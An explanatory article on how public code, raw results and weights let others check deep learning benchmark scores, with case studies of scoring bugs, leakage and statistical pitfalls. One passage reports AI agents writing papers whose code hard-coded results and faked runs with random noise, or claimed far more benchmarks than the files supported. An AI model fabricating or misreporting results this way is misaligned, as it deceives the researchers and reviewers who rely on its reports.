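# Reproducibility of deep learning benchmark results: what public code, raw results and pretrained weights let others check

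## How a benchmark score is produced and what it means to reproduce one

A benchmark is a fixed set of test data and a scoring rule, which deep learning researchers use to compare models. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output fits a set of examples. A paper that introduces a new method usually reports the method's benchmark scores next to those of older or simpler methods, called baselines, and this comparison is the main evidence for the new method.

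Reproducibility is, roughly, whether other people can obtain the same result. It matters in deep learning because readers don't see the long computation that produces a paper's score. How much of that computation they can check depends on the artefacts, which are the files the authors release with the paper. The main ones are the code, the raw results (scores before averaging, and the model's output on each test example) and the pretrained weights, which let others run a model without training it.

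### The stages behind a score

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) shows most of the stages in producing a benchmark score. Parra asked whether language models that learn only from computer code come to represent sentences in a way that resembles the human brain. Parra trained 25 GPT-2 small models on five corpora: simple English stories from TinyStories, Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions as assembly and as machine code. Each corpus was used to train five models with different seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. Parra then measured how well each model's internal activity predicts the recorded brain responses of people reading or hearing language. The score is a correlation, so higher is better. The English-trained models beat the average of the code-trained ones by 0.053 on the Pereira-243 benchmark and by 0.059 on Tuckute2024. Parra is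 also unusually open about what went wrong during the work.

Researchers first divide the data into parts. The model learns from the training set. The validation set is kept out of training and guides decisions such as when to stop. The test set is used for the final score and should not inform any choices. Parra held out 10% of each corpus for validation and used the brain recordings as test data. The record of this stage is the dataset itself, with a list of which part each item went into. Without that record, others cannot check for duplicates. Only 59,456 of the 165,440 Python files are distinct, and in one of the splits 72.8% of the validation documents also occur in the training documents, so the models look better at unfamiliar Python than they are. Parra found this by auditing the stored files; a results table would not have shown it. Many papers do not describe their splits. *Sources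 of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 survey of AI papers in which 30% specified the test set and 16% the validation set.

Preprocessing turns raw data into the form the model takes in. For a language model, this mostly means cutting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trimming whatever does not fit. The preprocessing code is the most useful file for checking this step. Parra's models take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and 417 of the 1,317 passages in Blank2014, a benchmark based on people listening to stories, are longer than that. The main scoring code sensibly drops the oldest tokens. The code for a second analysis, which compares the geometry of model and brain representations, dropped the newest ones, which made 411 passages identical to an earlier passage. Every model then scored close to zero.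 Parra noticed the problem and did not interpret the scores, but someone who had only the scores could have mistaken them for a finding about the brain.

Training leaves a log of settings, seeds and updates, which readers can use to spot unequal treatment of models. Parra gave every model the same maximum number of updates, but the corpora differ so much in size that the models went through the Python data 6.8 times and through only about a third of the assembly data. Readers can debate how much that matters only because these numbers are available. The logs for seed 42 are gone, so there is no record of how long those models trained.

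Researchers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust, and a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the weights. They usually choose the checkpoint by its error on the validation data. Without a record of everything they tried, a reader cannot tell whether they tuned their own method for weeks but used the baseline's existing settings. Gundersen and colleagues list such unequal tuning among 41 design choices that may cause false conclusions. Parra faced a similar choice, since each model has twelve layers and every layer gets a score. Parra decided in advance to use the mean over all twelve, to avoid picking a flattering layer afterwards.

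The chosen model then runs on the test data and produces an output for each item, such as an image label, an answer to a question or, in this case, a predicted brain response. A file listing these outputs by item would let others see if an author had mistakenly scored the model on training data, as has happened. Only 4% of the studies in the 2018 survey shared such files. Parra's scoring software returns only aggregates, so its results can't be analyzed by participant or by sentence.

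A metric reduces the outputs to one score per dataset, and the scoring script shows how. Brain-Score, the software that Parra used, takes the median over recording sites in the brain, while Parra takes the mean. For the seed-42 models, the two differ by 0.005 to 0.010. That difference is small compared with 0.053, but it is at least as large as the English advantage on Blank2014, which is 0.005. If an author compared new means with medians copied from an older paper, readers could not tell without the script.

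The next step is to average over datasets and seeds, using a table of scores by dataset and run. Parra reports the benchmarks separately. The four differences between English and code are 0.053, 0.059, 0.005 and 0.000. Their average, 0.029, would have suggested a modest general advantage, when two benchmarks show a clear advantage and the other two show no statistically significant one. Averaging over seeds can also hide differences between runs. Parra's seed-42 runs split the data differently from the rest and left out the markers between documents, so one in five of the runs behind each mean followed a slightly different procedure.

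Finally, a paper's claim that one method beats another rests on a statistical analysis, which the analysis script records. On Pereira-243, the English-trained models beat untrained models with random weights by 0.057, which is more than their lead over the code models. Yet only the smaller difference remains statistically significant after Parra's correction for running twelve tests, because there are just three untrained models, too few to give a good estimate of how much such models vary. Without the correction, an author could have claimed both differences.

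### Where the demand for release comes from

The demand that researchers hand over such files is older than deep learning. It goes back to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group, the Stanford Exploration Project, made images of the earth's interior from seismic data. In the early 1990s the group began to publish books on CD-ROM together with the programs behind the figures. A reader could delete a document's figures with one command and rebuild them with another. Schwab reports in *Reproducible research* that one document had 112 figures counted as easily reproducible, but only 60% of them rebuilt at the first test, and it took four tests before nearly all did. In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) applied the idea to wavelets, a tool of signal processing, and listed embarrassments from their own experience. In one, a composite of two true incidents,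 a colleague asks for the parameters behind a published figure, and its author admits to having forgotten them. They summarized Claerbout's view in a slogan, that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and the scholarship itself is the software and the instructions that generated the figures.

### Recomputation, rescoring and retraining

The *Preface* to a 2000 report by Claerbout's group, the Stanford Exploration Project, gives a weaker label, "conditional reproducibility", to figures that need 20 minutes or more of processing. For those figures, the staff checked only that the source code and the rebuilding commands existed. Many deep learning results would fall into this class. Raw results and weights therefore matter alongside code, because they let an outsider start the computation partway through.

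Recomputation means calculating the published tables and statistics again from the raw results. It requires those results, the analysis script and very little computation. Parra's release lets anyone recompute every reported statistic in minutes on an ordinary processor, without a model or brain data. The checker has to take the scores themselves as given.

Rescoring means running the released weights on the test data again and scoring the output. An outsider needs the weights, the test data, the preprocessing and scoring code, and usually a GPU, the type of processor on which most neural networks run. Rescoring takes far less computation than training. Parra's benchmarks contain 3,360 items in total, while each model with a surviving log processed about 490 million tokens in training.

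Retraining means training the model again from data and code and then scoring it. According to Parra, each model takes 10 to 11 hours to train on a single GPU, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to convert the text into tokens. All 25 models would therefore take roughly 290 to 425 hours, or 12 to 18 days on one GPU. A university group can manage that, but it cannot retrain the largest language models, for which *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) cites estimates in the millions of dollars.

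Parra supports all three kinds of check, but the second only partly, because only the seed-42 checkpoints are public, five of the 25 models. An outsider can rescore one model per corpus but cannot re-measure the spread between models. The claim of significance depends on that spread, since Parra's statistics treat each seed as one piece of evidence. Seed 42 is also the seed with the lost logs and the different data handling, so no model has both public weights and a training record. For the other 20 models, a sceptic must either accept the released scores or pay for retraining, though none of this is a reason to think the result wrong.

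### Reproduction and replication

People who carry out such checks disagree on what to call them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose artefacts pass review, calls a result *reproduced* when a different team obtains it with the authors' artefacts, and *replicated* when a different team obtains it with artefacts it made itself. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the swap but left old badges unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means today.

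*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) separates reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are the same. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability means consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) reviewed the competing definitions from Claerbout onward and chose not to separate the two terms. Gundersen defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions by following whatever documentation the original team shared, and classifies attempts by whether that team shared text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3) or all three (R4).

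These definitions classify even ordinary cases differently. Suppose a team reads a paper, writes its own code and trains the model on the original public dataset. The ACM would call a success a replication. Neither of the National Academies' terms fits, because the team uses the same data but different code. Gundersen would class it as a reproducibility experiment of type R3. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) applies another scheme to 27 methods for showing people how to overturn an automated decision, and calls this case "robust".

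From here on, *reproduction* means an attempt by other people to obtain a published result, with or without the authors' artefacts, and *replication* means a test of the same claim with new data or a new experimental design. The team with its own code and the old dataset is attempting a reproduction. Gundersen points out a trade-off in how much the authors share. Sharing more makes a reproduction easier, but a success with the same code and data supports the claim only for that code and data. A success with new code shows that the result does not depend on a quirk of the old program.

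### What counts as success

The strictest standard for judging a rerun is identical output, down to each prediction or digit. The National Academies consider this a reasonable expectation for most computations. It is reasonable for recomputation, but less so for retraining. Computers round numbers, so the order of a long addition slightly affects the sum, and a GPU that adds in parallel may not keep to one order. Parra warns that results are not bit-identical from one device to another.

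Identical output is also only weak evidence for a paper's claim. Gundersen argues that when other investigators run the same program on the same hardware, only the person pushing the button has changed, so the exercise has little if any value. The National Academies partly agree, since a rerun will repeat any mistake in the code, but they add that sharing code and data at least gives others the chance to find the mistake. Gundersen's view seems too harsh. An exact match shows that the released files can produce the published number, which is worth knowing because parameters get forgotten and logs get lost.

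A looser standard requires only a score within the variation expected between runs. Reviewers at computer systems conferences use this kind of standard. *Available Badges*, a sysartifacts guide to their artefact review, asks for results "within the allowed tolerance" that are consistent with the paper's main claims. Deciding how wide the tolerance should be is a statistical question.

The remaining standard is that a new team reaches the same conclusion. Gundersen and colleagues illustrate it with a 1998 paper in which a convolutional network (a design suited to images) beat a plainer network at reading handwritten digits. The authors published no code, so a new team would have to write its own and would get different error rates. The conclusion would still hold if the convolutional network did significantly better, or if the team used another metric and found the same winner.

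A rerun can pass one of these tests without settling another. Gundersen and colleagues describe a reproduction that used the original article, code and data, yet its performance differed from the published figure by almost two percentage points. They could not tell from its write-up whether it supported the original conclusion. The same deviation can also matter for one claim in a paper but not for another. On Pereira-243, an error of 0.01 in Parra's averages would not erase English's lead of 0.053 over code, but it could reverse the order of the C and assembly models, which scored 0.079 and 0.071.

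## What released code allows others to check

A paper's code usually consists of several programs, which preprocess the data, train the model, score it, tune the hyperparameters, run the baselines, and average the scores and build the tables. Authors often release only some of these programs, and each can contain different errors. A reader who has only the training code can check whether the new method matches its description, but not whether the authors compared it fairly with the baselines or calculated the metric correctly.

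### Reading the code and running it

Reading the code next to the paper mainly reveals mismatches between the two, such as a setting with one value in the text and another in the program. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well reading alone can identify reproduction problems. They collected 7,553 problems that people had reported while trying to reproduce 1,149 papers from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The reports came from GitHub, a site where researchers publish code and users can post public complaints, called issues. They then gave the papers and code to AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run commands, and asked them to predict, without running the code, which problems users would hit.

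The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers, and the exact problem for 59.7%. Newer models would probably do better. The agent did best on faulty setups and programs that crash at once, because a missing file or a broken import is visible in the text of the repository. It did worse on crashes late in a run and on programs that finish with the wrong number, which people often discover only by running the code. Without the paper, the agent found an exact match for only 50.7% of papers. Some problems can be identified only by comparing the code with the paper. For example, a program that goes through the data 50 times is wrong only if the authors wrote 100.

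Running the code can also reveal mismatches with the paper that readers have overlooked. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes experiments on authors' unmodified code, including one on MMD-FUSE, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The MMD-FUSE paper gives a value for a setting called the temperature, but the released code does not use that value. This doesn't show which is wrong, since the text may contain an error or the authors may have run something other than the code they released. The experimenters recorded the finding as inconclusive because they had set no rule in advance for deciding such a case.

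Released code can be run without training a model. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, built the models in sixteen public repositories for time series forecasting without training them, and counted their parameters. Many of the accompanying papers advertise how small their models are. SparseTSF had 925 parameters, which matches the reported 0.92 thousand. For FITS, a common baseline, different papers report sizes between 462 and 133,600 on the same electricity data, a factor of 289. The code gives about 11,800 and 21,000 for the two settings concerned. Some of the discrepancy may come from conventions, such as whether a complex number counts as one parameter or two, but the papers do not state which convention they use.

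### Ties in knowledge graph completion

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). In knowledge graph completion, the model fills in the missing part of a triple. Given "Paris, capital of", it scores every entity in the graph as a candidate. The program then sorts the candidates by score and records the rank of the correct one. The usual metric is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank over all test facts, so a perfect model gets 1.

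Around 2018 and 2019, papers on several new neural networks reported large but uneven gains. ConvKB scored 21.8% higher than an older model, ConvE, on the dataset FB15k-237, but 42.3% lower on another, WN18RR. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, ran the original code and found that ConvKB and a similar model, CapsE, gave many candidates exactly the same score. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates tied with the correct one. The average number of ties was 125 for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE, against 0.002 for ConvE. Both networks use a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This removed about 90% of the values, which made different candidates look the same.

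The scoring code placed the correct candidate first among ties, so a model that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect result despite having learned nothing. If 100 candidates, including the correct one, share the top score, the model gets rank 1 and a reciprocal rank of 1. If the code ordered ties at random, every rank from 1 to 100 would be equally likely. The average rank would be (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, and the expected reciprocal rank would be (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100)/100, or about 0.052. Placing the correct candidate first therefore multiplies the expected reciprocal rank by about nineteen.

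Sun and colleagues rescored the models on FB15k-237 under three rules for ties:

| Model | Published | Correct one first | Random order | Correct one last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

With random order, ConvKB and CapsE score well below the model they had supposedly beaten. KBAT had a different fault. Such models are also trained on false triples, which the program generates for contrast, and KBAT's code leaked information from the test triples into this step. KBAT's score collapsed when Sun and colleagues fixed the leak, before they applied the three rules.

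The gains in the published tables were so uneven that any reader could have become suspicious, but no reader could have learned from the tables that CapsE had a scoring problem and KBAT a training problem. Sun and colleagues also suspected TransGate's results but left them unchecked because they could find no public code for it.

### The last batch in time series forecasting

A forecasting model predicts the next values in a series, such as the hourly load on an electricity transformer. Researchers cut the test data into overlapping windows, each containing past values and the values that follow. The program feeds these windows to the model in batches. The last batch is usually incomplete, and a setting called "drop last" discards it. This does little harm in training if the program shuffles the data, because it will use the discarded windows on another pass, but in testing the setting removes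 the same windows from the score every time.

*Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) gives a test set of 2,161 windows for one setting of ETTh1, a popular electricity transformer dataset. With batches of 32, the program would fill 67 batches and drop the remaining 17 windows. With batches of 64 it would drop 49, and with batches of 128 it would drop 113, about 5% of the test set. Batch size should affect only speed and memory at this stage, but here it also changes which windows are tested. If the program goes through the windows in time order, it drops the latest ones, which are furthest from the training data and may well be harder to predict. The paper uses a batch size of exactly 2,161, so a single batch holds every window.

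Ait Yahia and colleagues trace the error to the code of Informer, an early Transformer model for forecasting, and say later projects inherited it from there. They credit its discovery to the FITS repository and to TFB, a forecasting benchmark. When they checked the repositories in their audit in September 2026, five still dropped the last batch by default. They did not count a repository that predates the discovery, or one that tests with batches of one and so loses nothing.

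One of the five, xPatch, keeps the setting on purpose to match the published scores of its baselines, and its documentation points to separate results without it. That is defensible because xPatch discloses the choice, but a reader who compares its default score with one from a corrected repository is still comparing results on slightly different test sets. SparseTSF handles this better by printing results from before and after the correction. An ordinary results table doesn't show any of this, because every score is a correct average over the windows that the program kept.

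### Choosing the epoch on test data

Training passes through the data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Accuracy on unseen data goes up and down from one epoch to the next. Some programs score the model on the test set after every epoch and report the best result, instead of using the validation set to choose an epoch. This is a form of leakage because the test data is used to choose the model.

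Reporting the test score from the best epoch inflates results most on small test sets. Two of the 30 datasets in the UEA archive, the standard collection for time series classification, have only 15 test examples. A program that guesses at random between two classes would get at least 11 of 15 right in about 6% of attempts. The best of 20 independent attempts would reach that score about 70% of the time. Successive epochs resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but choosing the best can never lower the score.

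*Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time series classification, calls the tendency to maximise test accuracy over epochs the most serious problem with recent deep learning papers in the field. Shared code may be one source of the problem. In *MambaSL*, Jung and Kim (2026) mention reports of leakage in the classification part of the Time-Series-Library, a collection of models that they used for their experiments. To allow for this, they retrained their model and kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss, which can be chosen without the test data. Its accuracy was lower than with the library's default procedure, but still competitive with the strongest older methods. Their main comparison, in which their model came first, used the default procedure. The other neural networks presumably had the same advantage, so the ranking among the networks may be right even if the scores are too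 high. But some baselines, such as nearest-neighbour matching, have no epochs to choose from, so the comparison with them looks uneven.

Released code can show that a program used test scores to choose the best training epoch. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) reports that this error often sits in a single "if" statement in the training loop, which compares the current test score with the best one so far. It lists eight papers with public code that probably have the problem. Many studies of micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary movements of the face, use cross-validation. Each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, so the program can pick a different best epoch for every part. Nobody could do that for a new video, whose correct label is unknown. A paper might describe this procedure as "early stopping", which is a valid method when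 it relies on validation data. The list leaves out papers whose code is private, since nobody can check them for the same mistake.

### The code that is usually missing

Released code often lacks the part needed to settle a question. In *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024) examined 56 papers from 2019 to 2022 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Forty-one papers linked to a repository, but five of the links led to an empty repository or to none at all, leaving 36 papers (64.3%) with some code. Almost all of the 36 had code for the new model, and more than two-thirds had code for preprocessing. But 75% of the 36 had no code for the baselines, and only 13.8% had code for tuning. Readers could therefore inspect the code for both the new model and the baselines in only about nine of the 56 papers.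 These figures may overstate how much can be checked, because Mukhtar and colleagues did not try to run any of the code.

Without the baseline code, others can't check half of the comparison. Authors who reimplement a baseline may introduce a mistake that weakens it, and those who copy its score from an earlier paper may be using a different data split or scoring script. Mukhtar and colleagues also found no information about how authors had tuned the baselines in 78% of cases, and no paper reported the baselines' best settings. They suspect that the tuning was sometimes unequal. This is plausible, because tuning takes a long time and authors who had done it would probably have mentioned it, but nobody can confirm it for a particular paper without the tuning code.

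### Code that no longer works

Even a complete release can stop working when the software libraries it depends on change. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, reran 12,106 notebooks from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. A notebook is a document that combines code with its output. All of the notebooks had previously run successfully on Kaggle in ten minutes or less and received a score, and none needed outside data. But in a recent version of Kaggle's software environment, only 3,171 of them (26%) reproduced their score. More than half raised errors and produced no valid file of predictions.

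One notebook reached an accuracy of 0.875 with XGBoost, a library that builds models from decision trees. Its data had seven classes numbered 1 to 7, but newer versions of XGBoost require the numbering to start at 0, so the training step now fails. The method isn't at fault, and someone who knew the cause could fix it in a minute.

Jin and colleagues tried installing the old versions of the libraries as a remedy, but the share that reproduced fell to 12%. Kaggle no longer offers copies of its environments that are more than two years old, so they had to infer the versions from release dates, and the reconstructed environments brought new failures. The result is therefore weak evidence against using old versions, but it is a good reason to save the exact environment at publication, for example in a container.

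Some failures in this study have causes other than decay. Kaggle keeps the answers to many of its test sets secret, so Jin and colleagues scored the notebooks on part of the training data that they had held back. A working notebook can therefore score differently from the original. But their criterion is lenient when scores vary a lot between runs. A notebook with varying scores passed if a statistical test on up to ten runs found no significant difference from the original, and such a test easily misses differences when the variation is large.

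They also built a system in which a language model repairs the failing notebooks. With GPT-5.2, it repaired 3,292 of 8,210. In a sample they inspected by hand, only 71.5% of the repaired notebooks still did the same thing as the original. One type of repair changes the code to bring its score closer to the published one. This is useful to someone who wants a working program, but the resulting match is weak evidence for the published score because the code was changed to approach it.

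In the GitHub issues that Li and colleagues collected, the most common problem was what they call a silent wrong setup, which made up 52 to 59% of the reports at each conference. The released files do not match the experiment in the paper, even if each script runs. For instance, the configuration may be different or the checkpoint may be the wrong one. These mismatches are harder to notice than crashes. The other categories are immediate crashes, late crashes, and programs that finish but give results that differ from the paper's. In one repository, users worked out that the instructions for testing on real data were a copy of those for simulated data and did not work.

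These proportions describe reported problems. They do not show how many papers have problems, because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one report. Users may also give up after the first obstacle, and a repository that nobody tries will attract no complaints. An agent that examined three repositories with no reported issues listed 18 concerns, and a manual check supported 14 of them.

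### Reviewers with access to the files

Reviewers could find such problems before publication, but they often miss errors when reading a manuscript. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which reviewers noticed between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined what changes when reviewers can see a paper's code, logs and results as well as its text. They had three AI agents run experiments and write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer judged the manuscripts alone, and then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to those files. Finally, Zhang and colleagues compared the papers with the files and found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

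Some of the mismatches between the papers and their files were serious. In a paper by Kimi Code on adapting image models, the program contained the benchmark results as fixed numbers and produced the "runs" by adding random variation to them. Several analyses in the paper had no code. A paper by Claude Code on compilers reported an evaluation on 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. Someone reading only the manuscripts would have had little chance of noticing these problems.

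Average scores also fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points on a ten-point scale when the reviewers had the files. But the two rounds used different reviewers. Among the three agents in the second round, the strictest gave scores 2.8 points lower on average than the most lenient, so the change of reviewers could easily account for the whole drop.

Reviewers who have the files may also fail to act on them. The agents had instructions to reject any paper whose numbers did not match its results. Yet they gave the compiler paper an average score of 5.33, slightly below the 5.60 from the reviewer who saw only the manuscript, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. The human check revealed the discrepancy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a similar weakness in automated checkers, which caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but a smaller share of the inconsistencies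 between paper and code. The rates in Zhang and colleagues' study apply to particular AI systems from early 2026 and are not estimates for human authors, although the same kinds of mismatch could occur in anyone's work.

### Which version produced the number

Released code may differ from the code or settings that produced the published scores. PhaseFormer, another small forecasting model, has about 1,200 parameters for most datasets, according to its paper. But the released script for Traffic, a dataset of road sensor readings, builds models with about 38,700 or 276,000 parameters, depending on how far ahead they forecast. Ait Yahia and colleagues could not determine which configuration had produced the published Traffic scores, so the size of the model behind them is uncertain by a factor of about 240. They call this a reproducibility gap rather than an error, which seems fair. The published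 accuracy may well be genuine, since in one of the PhaseFormer paper's own experiments, a version with 37,000 parameters had almost the same forecasting error as one with 1,700.

The fault prediction repositories raise the same doubt. Mukhtar and colleagues often found fixed hyperparameters in code whose authors had described a systematic search for the best ones. These could be the values the search selected, or the last ones the authors tried before uploading the files.

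Repositories also change after publication. The check for the "drop last" error covers the code as it stood in September 2026, and a program that keeps every window today may have dropped some when its authors made their tables. GitHub's version history can show when somebody changed the line, but not which version the authors ran or whether it included edits they had not saved to the repository.

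## What raw results allow others to check

Raw results record a run's output, so they are useful even when nobody knows which version of the code produced it. A more detailed file lets a reader redo more of the calculation.

### Three levels of detail

The least detailed results files contain one score per dataset. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released the raw benchmark scores of 16 language models and the evaluation code. With such scores, a reader can check the arithmetic, take a different kind of average, leave out a suspect dataset or add a competing model to the comparison.

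Scores by dataset can also expose clerical errors. *Bake off redux*, the review of time series classification, has a table with the accuracy of nine methods on 30 new datasets. Two of the methods have odd values in three neighbouring rows:

| Dataset | Two methods, as printed (%) | Same values, reordered (%) | Other seven methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneHeartbeatSound | 89.35, 91.61 | 64.58, 66.23 | 47.59 to 66.87 |
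| PickupGestureWiimoteZ | 64.58, 66.23 | 78.40, 81.73 | 63.66 to 84.67 |
| PLAID | 78.40, 81.73 | 89.35, 91.61 | 77.40 to 93.92 |

As printed, the two methods are far ahead of the rest on the first dataset and weak on the other two. After reordering, their results are in line with the rest on all three. The new order is what a program would produce by sorting capital letters before lowercase ones, which puts PLAID ahead of PhoneHeartbeatSound. Somebody probably combined two columns sorted one way with seven sorted the other. Reordering doesn't change the mean over all 30 datasets, but a reader who counted wins from the printed table would get at least one wrong.

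The next level of detail is a score for each dataset and seed. These scores show how much a method varies from run to run and allow closer comparisons between methods. *Bake off redux* split each dataset into training and test data 30 times, using the split's number as the seed. Someone with a new method can recreate split 17, for example, and compare the methods on identical data. Split 0 is the archive's original split, so people whose older results cover only that split can use the scores too.

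The most detailed file has the model's output on every test example. Readers can use it to calculate unreported metrics, combine the predictions of several models or look for mislabeled test examples.

### Six datasets and two winners

Suppose model A beats model B by 1 point on each of five datasets and loses by 12 points on a sixth. A's mean score is then (12 − 5 × 1)/6 ≈ 1.17 points lower than B's, so B would look like the better model in a paper that printed only the means. A reader with all six differences can ask whether A has a real weakness or the sixth dataset has a fault. Without that dataset, A leads by 1 point. Leaving it out is reasonable if it has a fault, such as wrong labels, that would disqualify it whichever model had won, but not just because A did badly on it.

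The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common way to judge whether such differences could be due to chance. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The five differences of 1 share ranks 1 to 5, so each gets the average rank of 3, and the difference of 12 gets rank 6. The ranks of the datasets each model won add up to 5 × 3 = 15 for A and 6 for B. If the models were equally good, all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. In 34 of them the smaller rank sum is 6 or less, so p = 34/64 = 0.53, far above the usual limit of 0.05. With six datasets, p can fall below 0.05 only if one model wins on all of them, which happens in 2 of the 64 patterns (p = 0.03).

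The size of the one large loss does not affect this test. If A had lost by 2 points on the sixth dataset, its mean would have been 0.5 points higher than B's, and if it had lost by 120, its mean would have been 19 points lower, but the rank sums would be 15 and 6 in both cases. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) point out in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the Wilcoxon test also assumes a symmetric distribution of differences. Five small gains and one large loss hardly look symmetric. The sign test, which only counts wins, does not assume symmetry, but it detects fewer real differences. Here it gives p = 0.22, so neither test supports a claim for either model.

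Real leaderboards often have the same conflict between the mean and the individual datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed ten public leaderboards from their released scores, without running a model. For each pair of top models, Oh applied three checks to the one with the better mean: whether it wins on more than 60% of the datasets, whether its mean lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between datasets, and whether it would keep its lead if any fifth of the datasets were removed. In the example above, B would pass only the second check, with a lead of 0.22 standard deviations.

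The model with the better mean failed at least one check in 39% of pairs on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and in 75% on a forecasting leaderboard that uses squared errors. Over all 1,702 pairs, it failed at least one check in 52%. That figure depends on the thresholds Oh chose, and the third check is harsh because it removes whichever datasets favour the leader most. Most pairs involve no claim to first place, but on MMLU failures were most common among the ten best models, where such claims are made. On the two leaderboards with only eight datasets each, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in fewer than one pair in ten.

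### Average ranks and the choice of competitors

Papers that compare many methods often rank them on each dataset and then average the ranks. In the example, A's average rank is (5 × 1 + 2)/6 = 1.17 and B's is 1.83. A critical difference diagram places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that do not differ significantly with a bar. The traditional version uses the Nemenyi test, in which two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks exceeds

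CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a value that grows with k and comes from a statistical table. For two methods q is 1.96, so on six datasets CD is 0.80. The gap between A and B is 0.67, which is less than CD, so a bar joins them.

Now suppose the comparison also includes A′, a variant of A that scores half a point less than A on every dataset. The order on the first five datasets is A, A′, B, and on the sixth it is B, A, A′. A's average rank is still 1.17, but B's drops to 2.67. The gap between them has grown to 1.50 and CD only to 1.35, so A now counts as significantly better than B, although no score of either model has changed. The formula is an approximation meant for more than ten datasets, but the problem also occurs in larger comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 54 datasets and compared naive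 Bayes with hidden naive Bayes alongside each possible pair of the other five. The difference was significant with seven of the ten pairs.

They recommend tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0002 for the same two classifiers, regardless of which other classifiers were included. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, warn that authors could deliberately exploit the weakness of critical difference diagrams, and propose a matrix of pairwise comparisons instead. *Bake off redux* keeps the diagrams but bases them on pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The choice of competitors still has some influence, but authors gain nothing by adding weak variants, because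 doing so can only make significance harder to reach.

With the scores for each dataset, readers can run their own statistical tests and find mistakes in the published ones. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) describe such a case in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*. Their benchmark ranked methods that predict bugs in one software project from data about others. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that one method had a higher mean score than another but a worse rank, and confirmed from the released raw data that the means were right. Herbold and colleagues then found that they had mistaken test statistics for average ranks in the output of a statistics package. The raw scores were correct and the leading method stayed first, but models trained on data from the same project moved from the middle of the ranking to a close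 second.

The correction also seems to contain a mistake. It gives a critical difference of about 1.26 for 135 methods and 62 datasets. The square root in the formula for the critical difference is 7.02, and q is at least 1.96 at the 5% level, so the critical difference should be at least 13.8. If Herbold and colleagues used the smaller value, their new ranking separates methods whose ranks do not differ significantly. Anyone can check this from the raw data in a few minutes.

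### Scores that cannot occur

Many authors release no raw results, but sometimes the published scores are enough to reveal an error. On 40 test images, a model that gets 37 right has an accuracy of 0.925, and one that gets 38 right has 0.950, so a single run cannot give 0.931. The mean of two or three runs cannot give it either. The mean of four runs can, because 149 correct answers out of 160 make 0.93125. The mean of five runs can be 0.930 or 0.935, but nothing in between. If a paper reports 0.931 as an average of five runs on 40 images, either the score or the description is wrong.

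*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) applies this idea in a general method for tasks with two classes, positive and negative. Papers on such tasks often report accuracy together with sensitivity, the share of positives that the model gets right, and specificity, the same share for negatives. The method searches for whole numbers of correct answers that would produce all the reported scores at once, allowing for rounding. If there are none, the scores cannot have come from the experiment as described.

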